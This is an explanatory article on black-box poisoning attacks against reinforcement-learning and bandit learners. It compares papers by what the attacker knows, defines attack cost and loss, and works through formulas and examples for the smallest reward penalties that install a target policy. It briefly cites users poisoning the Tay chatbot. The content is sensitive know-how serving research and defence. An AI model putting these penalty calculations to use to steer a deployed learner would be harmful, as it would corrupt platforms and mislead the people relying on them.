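# Black-box poisoning attacks: misleading a learner without knowing its environment or its algorithm

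## What is a poisoning attack, and what is there for an attacker to know?

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the experience a machine-learning system learns from during training, so that it learns behaviour the attacker wants. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, is vulnerable because the rewards often come directly from the public. A recommendation system may count clicks and purchases as rewards, and a chatbot may use the mood of the user's reply. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) give the example of the chatbot Tay, which a group of Twitter users deliberately taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks shortly after its release.

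*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a more ordinary case. A seller on an e-commerce platform fakes purchases, reviews and comments to get a product promoted. The platform's ranking system learns from such feedback and moves the product up. The seller usually has only a vague idea of how the market behaves and which ranking algorithm the platform is running.

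Unlike poisoning, a test-time attack, or evasion attack, leaves the trained system unchanged and deceives it while it operates. A seller with no access to the training might doctor a product photograph so that the finished ranking system misreads it. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the video game Pong, where an attacker changes some pixels on the screen and a program that would have moved its paddle up moves it down. The program's rule for picking moves stays the same, so the harm ends when the attacker stops, whereas poisoning changes the rule and its effect outlasts the attack. However, an attacker cannot always get at the training, as *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, and may then be limited to test-time attacks.

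### The learner and its environment

Researchers model the environment, meaning whatever the learner acts in, as a Markov decision process with a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. A reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the average reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance that the next state is $s'$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. On the seller's platform, a state might be a customer with a search query, an action might be an ordering of the results, and a reward might be a purchase.

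A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state. To compare policies one has to look past the next reward, since an action that pays little now may lead to a state that pays well later. The value function $V$ and the action-value function $Q$ take account of this. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, define them for a learner that works in episodes of $H$ steps, where $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$:

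$$V_h^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'} \,\Big|\, s_h=s,\ \pi\Big], \qquad Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'} \,\Big|\, s_h=s,\ a_h=a,\ \pi\Big].$$

$V$ is the total reward the learner can expect from step $h$ to the end of the episode if it is in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. $Q$ is the same total if the learner first takes action $a$, regardless of $\pi$, and then follows $\pi$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ has the highest value in every state, written $V^*$. For tasks with no fixed end, papers use a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$.

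A learner starts out without knowing $R$ or $P$ and loses reward while it explores. Regret adds up that loss. If the learner follows policy $\pi^k$ in episode $k$, and the episode begins in state $s_1^k$, its regret after $K$ episodes is

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_1^{*}(s_1^k)-V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1^k)\big],$$

the total by which it has fallen short of someone who used the best policy from the first step. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T=KH$, so that $\text{Regret}(K)/T$ tends to zero. The name is a little misleading, since the total may go on growing for ever. A learner with a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ has lost 100 units of reward after 10,000 steps and 1,000 units after a million, but its average loss per step has dropped from 0.01 to 0.001. Many standard algorithms come with a proof of this kind, and the property helps attackers too,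 because a learner that reliably finds the best policy can also be relied on to find the one an attacker has made look best.

The simplest environment is the bandit, a Markov decision process with a single state. The name comes from a gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, pays best. Each action is an "arm" $i$ with an unknown average reward $\mu_i$, and pulling an arm does not affect later rewards from any arm. If $i^*$ is the best arm and $I_t$ is the arm the learner pulls in round $t$, the regret becomes $\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_{i^*}-\mu_{I_t})$. News sites use bandit algorithms to choose which article to show, with clicks as rewards. The bandit is a convenient first case for the theory of attacks because neither the learner nor the attacker has to find out any transition probabilities.

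### Where an attacker can tamper

At each step of the learning loop, the learner observes a state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. An attacker can interfere at several points in this loop. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) illustrates them with a recommender system. The attacker can falsify the reward by blocking a user's click or inventing one. They can falsify the state, for example by raising a teenager's recorded age so that the system learns to recommend unsuitable things. They can also alter the action by adding a fake item to the list of recommendations.

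Reward poisoning has the largest literature. Where the public supplies the rewards, as in the seller's case, an attacker can poison them without breaking into the system. Attacks could also happen inside the system. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, note that large companies spread the work of a bandit algorithm over several machines, and an attacker could interfere where one module matches rewards to arms or passes the records to another.

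Action poisoning is less direct. The attacker replaces the learner's action $a$ with another action $\tilde a$ before the environment receives it, for instance by altering the brake signal in a self-driving car. The reward and the next state then result from $\tilde a$, but the learner, unaware of the switch, attributes them to $a$. Liu and Lai stress that this leaves the attacker little freedom. If there are only a few actions, the attacker can only choose among the real consequences of those actions, whereas an attacker who poisons rewards can set the reward directly.

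An attacker may also change the environment itself. In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) consider attackers who alter both the rewards and the transition probabilities. In their stock-keeping example, supply and demand determine how the state of a warehouse changes, so someone who can influence demand can change the transitions. This kind of attack leads the learner into a different state, which it sees correctly, whereas an attack on observed states only misreports where the learner is.

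In batch or offline learning, there is no live loop to interfere with. The learner works from a stored list of records, each holding a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the attacker edits the list before learning begins. Ma and colleagues show that an attacker can succeed by editing only the rewards. Zhang and colleagues consider this easier than attacking a live learner, since the attacker has all the data at once. Against a live learner, the attacker must decide on each change before the later data exist, and those data depend on how the learner responds. More recent work has extended reward and action poisoning to several learners that share an environment and, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes, to federated learning, where many participants train a model jointly.

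### What the attacker wants, and how to measure it

In most of this literature, the attacker wants the learner to adopt a target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$, which specifies one action for each state. Any other action in that state is a non-target action. The seller's target policy would put the seller's product first for every relevant search. Zhang and colleagues allow a looser version, in which the attacker accepts several actions in some states and has no preference in others.

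Sun and colleagues also study an attacker who only wants the learner to do badly. This goal is usually harder for an attacker who does not know the environment, because the attacker must first work out which behavior counts as doing badly. For example, luring the learner into the action with the lowest immediate reward can backfire if that action leads to a state with much higher rewards.

Two quantities measure how an attack goes. Attack cost is how much the attacker has changed in total, and attack loss is how often the learner departs from the target policy. For action poisoning Liu and Lai count both in steps:

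$$\text{Cost}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\big(\tilde a_h^k\neq a_h^k\big),\qquad \text{Loss}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\big(a_h^k\neq\pi^{\dagger}(s_h^k)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For reward poisoning the usual cost is the sum of the changes, $\sum_t |r_t-r'_t|$, where $r'_t$ is the reward the learner sees in place of $r_t$. An attacker who has rewards of its own to gain, instead of a fixed target policy, can measure loss by how far those rewards fall short of the best possible.

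In a strong attack, both cost and loss grow more slowly than $T$. The share of steps in which the learner departs from the target policy then shrinks towards zero, as does the attacker's average cost per step. Jun and colleagues prove a stronger result for two common bandit algorithms. The attack's cost is proportional to the logarithm of $T$, so it only doubles when $T$ grows from a thousand to a million.

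Results from different papers are not always directly comparable, because the papers define "attack cost" differently. Rakhsha and colleagues, in the 2021 paper with the seller, include in it a penalty $\lambda$ for each departure from the target policy, and average the total over all steps. Zhang and colleagues cap each change of reward at $\Delta$ and use "attack cost" for the number of rounds in which the learner's Q-values disagree with the target, which is closer to what Liu and Lai call loss.

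### Two things an attacker may not know

An attacker may not know the environment or may not know the learner. Knowing the environment means knowing $R$ and $P$, or in a bandit, the average reward of each arm. Knowing the learner means knowing which algorithm it runs, with which settings, and perhaps its current internal state, such as its table of Q-values. An attacker can have one kind of knowledge without the other. For example, a seller with years of experience may understand the market well but not know how the ranking algorithm works, while a former engineer of the platform may know the algorithm but not the market.

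Much of the early theory gave the attacker both kinds of knowledge, and it had a good mathematical reason. With both in hand, the attacker can work out the smallest change that does the job. Ma and colleagues set this up for a learner that estimates the environment from a stored dataset and then computes the best policy for its estimate. If $r^0$ is the list of original rewards and $r$ the poisoned list, the attacker solves

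$$\min_{r}\ \|r-r^0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) \ge Q(s,a)+\varepsilon \ \text{ for every state } s \text{ and non-target action } a.$$

Here $Q$ stands for the values the learner will compute from the poisoned data, and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. The condition makes the target action the best one in every state, so the attacker can write that action into the learner's equations in advance. This leaves a convex problem with linear constraints, and standard software can find its true minimum. A solution exists for every target policy.

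The smallest example has two states, A and B. In each, the learner can stay, for a reward of 1, or move to the other, for a reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever is worth $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$, and moving once before staying is worth $0.9\times 10=9$, so the learner stays. The attacker wants the learner to move every time, with moving worth at least 1 more than staying. The optimal attack swaps the rewards, which makes moving worth 10 and staying worth 9. It changes four recorded rewards by 1 each, so the change has length $\sqrt{1+1+1+1}=2$. In a larger simulation with a vehicle and 400 records, the change had length 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, and the vehicle drove close to the attacker's destination. To calculate these attacks, the attacker needs the dataset and must know exactly how the learner turns it into estimates.

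Knowing the environment also helps against live learners. The target policy is safely the best only if it beats every other policy by a margin, and with 10 states and 4 actions there are 1,048,575 others. In their 2020 paper on environment poisoning, Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough to compare the target with the 30 policies that differ from it in one state. Scoring those 30 still requires knowing $R$ and $P$. The attacker in that paper knows both, and does not need to know the learner's algorithm.

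Zhang and colleagues show most clearly how knowledge of the learner can help an attacker. Their attacker sees the Q-table at every step. An attack that reacts to the table can install the target policy in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, while one that ignores it may need exponentially many. To be this fast, the attacker must be allowed larger single changes and must care about only a small number of states.

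Jun and colleagues objected early on that few real attackers are so well informed. An attacker who knew the average reward of every arm could easily attack a bandit by subtracting just enough reward, whenever the learner pulled a non-target arm, to make that arm look worse than the target. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack and dismiss it as impractical, because the attacker almost never knows those averages. Sun and colleagues grant that an attacker could conceivably have full knowledge of a small environment with a finite table of states, but think such knowledge is hard to get in large ones. Gathering it by experiment may also be too expensive, for instance in a financial market. Rakhsha and colleagues concluded in 2021 that warnings based on all-knowing attackers "might be pessimistic".

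The table sorts these papers by what their attackers know. Ma and colleagues appear in the first row because their attacker has the data that the learner will use to estimate the environment. Sun and colleagues appear twice because they consider two kinds of attacker. They call the one who knows the learner "white-box", although that attacker knows nothing about the environment. Papers also use "black-box" inconsistently.

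| | Learner known | Learner unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Environment known | Ma and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Rakhsha and colleagues, 2020 |
| Environment unknown | Jun and colleagues; Sun and colleagues | Sun and colleagues; Liu and Lai; Rakhsha and colleagues, 2021 |

The older results are still useful despite this criticism. An attacker who knows everything can do anything that an attacker who knows nothing can, so the informed attacker's lowest possible attack cost is a lower bound on the uninformed attacker's. Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) use the informed attack as the baseline for an attacker who starts without knowing the environment or the learner's algorithm.

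## What exactly does a "black-box" attacker not know?

A black box is a device whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose workings are hidden. In reinforcement learning, the box could be the environment or the learner, and researchers disagree about which must be hidden from the attacker. In the strict sense, a black-box attacker starts with no information about the environment's rewards and transitions or about the learning algorithm. Some papers use the term for attackers who know more than that, and one uses it for an attacker who knows less.

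Definitions of a "black-box" attacker differ on whether the attacker knows the environment's rewards and transitions, the learner's algorithm, and the learner's internal state, such as the parameters of its neural network. They also differ on whether the attacker has a target policy, what the attacker observes while the learner trains, and what the attacker can change.

### Definitions in the literature

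Sun and colleagues use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe only what the attacker knows about the learner. Neither attacker knows the environment or can experiment in it, so both learn about it by observing the learner's experience. The white-box attacker also knows the algorithm and copies the parameters of the learner's policy at every round of training. The black-box attacker cannot see those parameters and instead trains an imitation of the learner on the same data the learner receives, then tries out each planned change on the imitation. This requires knowing which algorithm to imitate, such as PPO or A2C (two common methods for training neural-network policies), and Sun and colleagues assume the attacker knows it. This attacker is therefore not black-box in the strict sense, because the learner's internal state is the only thing about the learner they don't know.

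The "unknown-unknown" setting of Rakhsha and colleagues is close to the strict sense of "black-box". Their attacker has a target policy but knows neither the environment nor the algorithm. At each step, the attacker sees the state, the learner's action and the true reward, and can replace the reward before it reaches the learner. It never sees the learner's internal calculations. The black-box attacker in Liu and Lai's 2021 paper has the same information but can replace actions instead of rewards. Liu and Lai use "white-box" more loosely, for any attacker with full information about the environment, the algorithm or the learner's earlier policies.

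*Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) calls its setting "double-black-box" because the attacker knows neither the environment nor the learner's algorithm. The attacker tampers with physical settings of the environment, such as the height of the terrain or the strength of the wind, which changes the transition probabilities. It also does not know in advance how a given setting affects those probabilities. It sees only the learner's states and actions, not the rewards.

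In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024), the attacker does not know the environment and does not need to know the learner's algorithm. The attacker falsifies the reward and the next state in each record of the learner's experience, but does not change the environment itself.

The terms change meaning again in work on several learners that share an environment. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) describes a "gray-box" attacker who has a target policy but no prior information about the environment or the algorithms. Most other authors would call this attacker black-box. The paper's "black-box" attacker also lacks the target policy, and has only a reward function of their own to maximize.

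The seller from the e-commerce platform could easily be in this position, knowing what a sale is worth but not whether it is more profitable to rank first in every search or only in searches by customers who rarely return goods. A seller who also knew the environment could calculate the answer, because a reward function and a fully known environment together determine the best policy. So the target policy is a separate piece of knowledge only when the environment is unknown.

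Without a target policy, attack loss is the shortfall in the attacker's own rewards. For several learners, Liu and Lai write it as

$$\text{Loss}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_{\dagger}^{*}(s_1^k)-V_{\dagger}^{\pi^k}(s_1^k)\big],$$

where $V_{\dagger}$ adds up the attacker's rewards instead of the learners', $V_{\dagger}^{*}$ is the highest value any joint policy could reach, and $\pi^k$ is the joint policy the learners follow in episode $k$.

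The table sets the definitions side by side, with each paper's own label in quotation marks.

| Attacker | Rewards and transitions | Algorithm | Internal state | Target policy | Observes | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, "white-box" | Unknown | Known | Known | Given, or the attacker only wants the learner to do badly | States, actions, rewards | States, actions or rewards |
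| Sun and colleagues, "black-box" | Unknown | Known | Unknown | As above | States, actions, rewards | States, actions or rewards |
| Rakhsha and colleagues, "unknown-unknown" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Given | States, actions, rewards | Rewards |
| Liu and Lai, 2021, "black-box" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Given | States, actions, rewards | Actions |
| Xu and colleagues, "double-black-box" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Given, as examples of the desired behavior | States, actions | Physical settings of the environment |
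| Li and colleagues, "black-box" | Unknown, except which next states are possible | Unknown | Unknown | Given | States, actions, rewards | Rewards and recorded next states |
| Liu and Lai, 2023, "gray-box" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Given | States, actions, rewards of all learners | Actions and rewards of all learners |
| Liu and Lai, 2023, "black-box" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; the attacker has a reward function | As above, plus the attacker's own rewards | Actions and rewards of all learners |

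The term "white-box" is also used inconsistently. Sun and colleagues use it to mean that the attacker knows the learner, while Liu and Lai, in their 2023 paper, use it to mean that the attacker has full information about the environment, whether or not it knows the learner's algorithm.

Every attacker in the table watches the learner's states and actions throughout training. "No prior information" refers to what the attacker knows before the first step. An attacker who sees enough steps can estimate the rewards and transitions.

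### Information the attacker still needs

Rakhsha and colleagues' attack takes eight inputs. The attacker freely chooses three: the probability of failure they will accept, the margin by which the target policy should beat all others, and how much more per step the attack may cost than an informed attacker's. The other five are facts about the task: the set of states, the set of actions, the discount factor, the probabilities with which an episode starts in each state, and the noise level $\sigma$, which measures how widely individual rewards scatter around their average.

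The attacker does not need exact values for some of these facts. An attacker who does not know $\sigma$ can overestimate it and lose only time. After $N$ observations of an action in a state, the margin of error for its average reward is proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so an attacker who assumes twice the true noise needs four times as many observations for the same certainty. The formulas also contain the total number of learners, which is not on the list of inputs. It appears only inside a logarithm, so an overestimate would do little harm.

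The set of states is harder to guess, and knowing it reveals something about the learner. On a shopping platform, a state is whatever the designers chose to record about a customer and a search. An outsider would not know whether this includes the customer's age or last ten purchases, so they could not tell whether two visits put the learner in the same state.

The discount factor, which determines how far ahead the learner plans, is formally part of the environment too, but in practice it is often a setting of the learner. An attacker who gets it wrong can fail. Suppose a learner earns 1 per step by staying in state A and 2 per step by staying in state B, and moving from A to B pays nothing. The attacker wants the learner to stay wherever it starts. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying in A is worth $1/(1-0.5)=2$, and moving to B and staying there is also worth $0.5\times 4=2$, so any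 penalty on moving, however small, is enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in A is worth 10 and moving is worth $0.9\times 20=18$, so the penalty has to exceed 8. If the true factor is 0.9, an attacker who guessed 0.5 would apply a tiny penalty, and the learner would still leave A.

The attacker also relies on the learner being competent. Rakhsha and colleagues assume that it takes clearly inferior actions in only a vanishing share of its steps, and that with probability at least $1-\beta$ it finds a policy within $\alpha$ of the best one. The attacker does not have to know $\alpha$ and $\beta$. However, the bound on the attack's cost holds only if

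$$\alpha<\frac{\mu_{\min}}{2\sqrt{2}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta<\frac{1}{8SA}.$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest discounted share of time that any policy spends in any state. With 10 states and 4 actions, $\mu_{\min}$ cannot be larger than 0.1. The learner then has to come within about 0.035 of the best policy's total discounted reward in more than 319 of every 320 runs. Since $\mu_{\min}$ must be above zero, the result does not cover environments with a state that some policy never visits.

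For action poisoning the environment has to meet a different condition, which in Liu and Lai's 2021 paper reads

$$V_h^{\dagger}(s)>\min_{a} Q_h^{\dagger}(s,a) \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and step } h,$$

where $V^{\dagger}$ and $Q^{\dagger}$ are the values under the target policy. In every state, at least one action must be worse than the one the attacker wants. An attacker who can only swap real actions needs something worse to swap in, or else the learner has no reason to prefer the target action. If the condition fails, cost or loss may grow in proportion to the number of steps.

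An attacker with no knowledge of the environment cannot check beforehand whether the target policy avoids the worst action in every state. In their simulation, with 10 states and 5 actions, Liu and Lai removed the worst action before drawing the target policy at random. Had they not, at any given step of the episode the policy would have included the worst action in at least one state with probability $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. A real attacker would not choose at random, but might well want the learner to take the worst action in some state. The learner also has to satisfy a stricter guarantee than ordinary no-regret learning, because the attack changes as the attacker gathers data. Liu and Lai require the learner to keep up with the best policy for each episode's version of the poisoned environment.

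Their 2023 attack on several learners has no such requirement about worse actions, since the attacker can also set rewards. Instead, the target action must give every learner a reward above zero in every state. This assumption is odd for the Liu and Lai attacker without a target policy, because it concerns a policy that the attacker has not yet found when the attack begins.

Li and colleagues assume the most explicit prior knowledge. For each state and action, their attacker knows which next states can occur, but not how likely each one is. The attacker needs this knowledge to stay inconspicuous, since a recorded jump to an impossible state could expose the attack. Li and colleagues call the assumption mild and say the attacker could collect the information by watching the learner beforehand. That might take a long time in a large environment, because rare transitions show up late.

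How much the attacker learns from the set of possible next states depends on the environment. Li and colleagues test their attack in a maze, where a move succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves the learner where it was. There, the set shows where the passages lead, but the attacker still has to find out the rewards and the success probability.

The maze test also makes the attacker's task easier by supplying plentiful, evenly spread data. The attacker learns from transitions that the environment generates for the learner, and in the test the environment generates one for every state and action in every iteration. A learner exploring a maze on its own would visit some cells repeatedly and might rarely enter others. The test shows that the attack can work with evenly spread samples, but not how well it would work with the uneven data that a live learner produces.

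In Xu and colleagues' method, the attacker trains a strategy on a stand-in learner before the real attack, restoring the original environment after each attempt. In a grid-world test, this took about 300 to 800 attempts, depending on how heavily the attacker was penalized for changing the terrain. The attacker does not have to know how the stand-in works, but must have one, along with an environment they can restart at will. They also need examples of the behavior they want. For a simulated moon lander, Xu and colleagues obtained the desired behavior by reshaping the rewards, which also requires an environment to train in.

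The attacker in Sun and colleagues' work must know how many rounds the training will last, because it can poison only a limited number of them and chooses which ones based on how many rounds of training remain. In a simulation, the experimenter sets this number, but a company that keeps its system learning indefinitely may not know it either.

### Is such an attacker realistic?

In 2021 Liu and Lai called the black-box setting "much more practical" than the white-box one, and the other authors make similar claims for their versions. One can object that these comparisons consider only what the attacker knows and ignore the access it needs. An attacker who sees every state and action and can rewrite every reward already has access to the training system or to the data channel that feeds it. Finding out which algorithm the learner runs may be far easier, since the standard algorithms are public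 and an attacker could guess that the learner uses one of a handful. Sun and colleagues assume the attacker knows the algorithm and still call the setting black-box.

Liu and Lai reply that their attacker only has to hijack the communication between the learner and the environment, without stealing information from either or attacking them. This is plausible for action poisoning. A self-driving car has to send a signal to its brakes, and someone who controls that connection doesn't need access to the program that decides when to brake. Reading the program would take a second break-in, and following the learner's internal state would take permanent access, because its parameters change with every update.

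The reply is convincing as a comparison between tapping the channel and reading the learner, but it does not show that tapping the channel is easy. The example that Rakhsha and colleagues use to motivate their work fits their model badly. A seller can add fake purchases and reviews, but cannot delete those of honest customers or see what other people search for. The attacker in the theorem replaces every reward that the first few learners receive with the result of a coin flip throughout their training, which on a shopping platform would mean controlling the feedback of all customers. The theorem also needs a long series of learners that train one after another on the same task. Rakhsha and colleagues suggest autopilots and personal assistants as cases where this happens, but a platform may have just one ranking system that is never retrained from scratch.

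An attack that changes little can still require a lot of access. Even an attacker who ends up altering one reward in a thousand has to be ready to intervene at every step, because the learner chooses when to try a non-target action.

Researchers also disagree about which kind of access is realistic. Sun and colleagues think it is often unrealistic for an attacker to be able to change an environment's transition probabilities. Xu and colleagues argue that outsiders can easily reach settings that affect those probabilities. Li and colleagues object that Xu and colleagues give no workable way to change such settings. The attacker Li and colleagues propose falsifies the recorded next state instead, which again requires intercepting the data. This may also be easier to notice, because in a continuous run the false next state would not match the state that begins the following record. The mismatch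 does not arise in the maze test, where the environment generates a separate transition for every state and action.

The objection about access is right about who could carry out these attacks, but it does not weaken the theorems, because an attack that needs no knowledge of the algorithm works just as well for someone who knows the algorithm. An insider who controls the rewards can use it without studying the learner. The most believable black-box attacker is probably someone who has access to the data but knows little about the learner, such as a contractor who processes a company's click records.

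## Why can an attacker steer a learner whose algorithm is unknown?

An attacker, such as a contractor who processes click records, may not know how the learner uses them, but can count on a competent learner to find a policy close to the best one and follow it most of the time. To steer the learner, the attacker only has to change the rewards so that the target policy becomes the best one. Calculating the right change requires knowing the environment, so we assume for now that the attacker knows the environment but not the algorithm.

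### A bandit with three arms

Suppose a news site uses a bandit algorithm to choose among three articles, or arms, whose average rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 clicks per showing. The attacker wants the site to show the third article and picks a margin $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. Whenever the learner pulls another arm, the attacker subtracts enough from the reward to put that arm's average 0.1 below the target's, which is 0.5 for the first arm and 0.2 for the second. The attacker leaves the target arm's rewards unchanged. The learner therefore receives average rewards of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 from the three arms.

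In this poisoned environment, every non-target pull adds 0.1 to the learner's regret. If its regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 50, it makes at most $50/0.1=500$ non-target pulls on average. The attacker changes rewards only on those pulls, by at most 0.5 each, so the attack costs at most 250 units of change. In general, if $N$ is the number of non-target pulls and $\Delta_{\max}$ the largest penalty,

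$$\mathbb{E}[N]\le \frac{\text{Regret}(T)}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{Cost}\le \Delta_{\max}\cdot\frac{\text{Regret}(T)}{\varepsilon},$$

where the regret is the learner's regret in the poisoned environment and the cost is an average too. If the regret grows more slowly than $T$, so do the number of non-target pulls and the cost. The calculation uses nothing about the algorithm except a limit on its regret.

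A better algorithm would not help the site, because the learner cannot tell this bandit from an untampered one whose articles really give rewards of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. An algorithm that did not settle on the target article under attack would also not settle on it in the untampered bandit, where it is the best choice, and so would have high regret there. Learners built to resist corruption avoid this problem by assuming some limit on the tampering.

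The attacker could also have made the target article look best by adding 0.5 to its reward each time the learner showed it. This would work just as well, but the attacker would have to add 0.5 in at least 9,500 of the 10,000 rounds, for a total change of at least 4,750 instead of 250. Jun and colleagues point out that raising the target's reward always requires a total change proportional to $T$, because a successful attack makes the learner pull the target arm almost all the time. In simulations with four and nine states, Rakhsha and colleagues compared an attack that left target actions alone with one that could alter them. The unrestricted attack needed much smaller changes when it altered the environment itself, but against a live learner its total change grew in proportion to time.

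A wider margin makes each change larger but allows fewer non-target pulls for the same regret. With a margin of 0.2, the penalties in the example rise to 0.6 and 0.3, but a regret of 50 now allows only 250 non-target pulls, so the attacker's changes total at most 150 units.

An attacker can't subtract half a click, but could delete five out of every nine clicks on the best article and one in three on the middle one. This lowers both averages to 0.4 and changes the rewards by the same amount on average. If readers clicked on the target article in only 5% of showings, though, deleting clicks could not put the others 0.1 below it. Jun and colleagues allow changes of any size and leave bounded and discrete rewards to later work.

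### The penalty when there are several states

With more than one state, it is not enough to compare immediate rewards, because a non-target action may lead to a better state. The penalty has to cancel that advantage as well. Rakhsha and colleagues, in the same work on environment poisoning, give each policy a score, which is its average reward per step:

$$\rho(\pi)=\sum_s \mu^{\pi}(s)\,R(s,\pi(s)).$$

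Here $\mu^{\pi}(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The attacker wants the target policy to beat every other policy's score by $\varepsilon$. As the 2020 result showed, it is enough to compare it with the policies that differ from it in one state. Write $\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\}$ for the policy that takes the non-target action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the target policy everywhere else. The difference between the two scores is

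$$\rho(\pi^{\dagger})-\rho(\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\})=\mu^{\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\}}(s)\,\big[V^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s)-Q^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s,a)\big].$$

If the attacker subtracts $\Delta(s,a)$ from the reward for action $a$, then $Q^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s,a)$ falls by exactly that amount. Nothing else in the equation moves, because the other values depend only on transitions and on the rewards of target actions, which the attacker leaves alone. The attacker needs the difference to be at least $\varepsilon$, and solving for the penalty gives the formula that Rakhsha and colleagues state as Lemma 4.2 of their 2021 paper:

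$$\Delta^*(s,a)=\Big[\,Q^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s,a)-V^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu^{\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\}}(s)}\,\Big]^+ .$$

The penalty for target actions is zero, and $[x]^+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The difference $Q-V$ is what the learner would gain by taking $a$ once and then returning to the target policy. The last term adds the margin. Dividing by $\mu$ makes it larger for states the learner seldom visits, because a mistake there hardly affects the average score and so needs a larger penalty. A bandit has only one state, so $\mu$ is 1 and the formula gives the penalties of 0.5 and 0.2 from the example.

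Take again the two-state learner that earns 1 per step by staying in A, 2 per step by staying in B, and nothing for moving either way, with a discount factor of 0.9. The attacker wants it to stay wherever it starts, with a margin of 0.1, and episodes start in A or B with equal probability. Staying in A is worth 10 and moving to B is worth 18, so $Q-V$ is 8. A learner that moves out of A is there only for the first step of half the episodes, so A's discounted share is $0.5\times(1-0.9)=0.05$. The margin term is therefore $0.1/0.05=2$, and the penalty for moving out of A is $8+2=10$. The target policy now scores 1.5, and moving out of A scores $0.05\times(-10)+0.95\times2=1.4$, exactly 0.1 less. Moving out of B needs no penalty because it is already worse than staying.

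The penalty of 10 is five times the largest real reward in this environment, but the attacker cannot use a smaller one. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that fixed penalties on non-target actions achieve the margin if and only if each penalty is at least $\Delta^*(s,a)$. The formula therefore gives the smallest possible penalty for every state and action at once.

Their Lemma 4.1 turns these penalties into a cost. They call a step $\varepsilon$-suboptimal if no policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best would take that action. After the attack the target policy is the only one that close to the best, so every non-target action is an $\varepsilon$-suboptimal step. For $L$ learners that each train for $T$ steps, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

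$$\text{Cost}(T,L)\le\big(\|\Delta\|_{\infty}+\lambda\big)\cdot\frac{\text{SubOpt}(T,\varepsilon,\delta/L)}{T}.$$

$\|\Delta\|_{\infty}$ is the largest penalty, and $\lambda$ is the amount this paper adds to the cost for each departure from the target policy. SubOpt is the largest number of $\varepsilon$-suboptimal steps a learner will take, except with probability $\delta/L$. Dividing $\delta$ by $L$ keeps the chance that any of the learners exceeds this number below $\delta$. The bound holds because the cost is averaged over all steps, and each step adds zero when the learner follows the target policy and at most $\|\Delta\|_{\infty}+\lambda$ when it does not. With 500 non-target pulls in 10,000 rounds, the bound for the news site is $(0.5+\lambda)\times0.05$, or $0.025+0.05\lambda$ per round.

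The bound is more useful to an attacker when the learner learns faster. Rakhsha and colleagues cite two standard algorithms for learning in episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions. UCRL2 has regret of order $\sqrt{H^4S^2AT}$, and UCBVI has regret of order $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$. With 10 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, these formulas give about 2 million and 63,000 after a million steps, leaving out constant factors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 2 million rules nothing out, because the learner cannot lose more than a million in that many steps. UCRL2 may do far better in practice, but an attacker could not yet count on it. An attacker can rely more on a learner with a stronger guarantee, such as UCBVI.

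### From attacks on particular algorithms to attacks on any

In 2018, Jun and colleagues studied an oracle attack on bandit learners, in which the attacker knows every arm's average reward. They proved that if the learner's regret over $T$ rounds is proportional to $\log T$, the total change the attacker makes to the rewards is too, whatever algorithm the learner uses. They then designed attacks that estimate the averages along the way, which worked against two particular algorithms.

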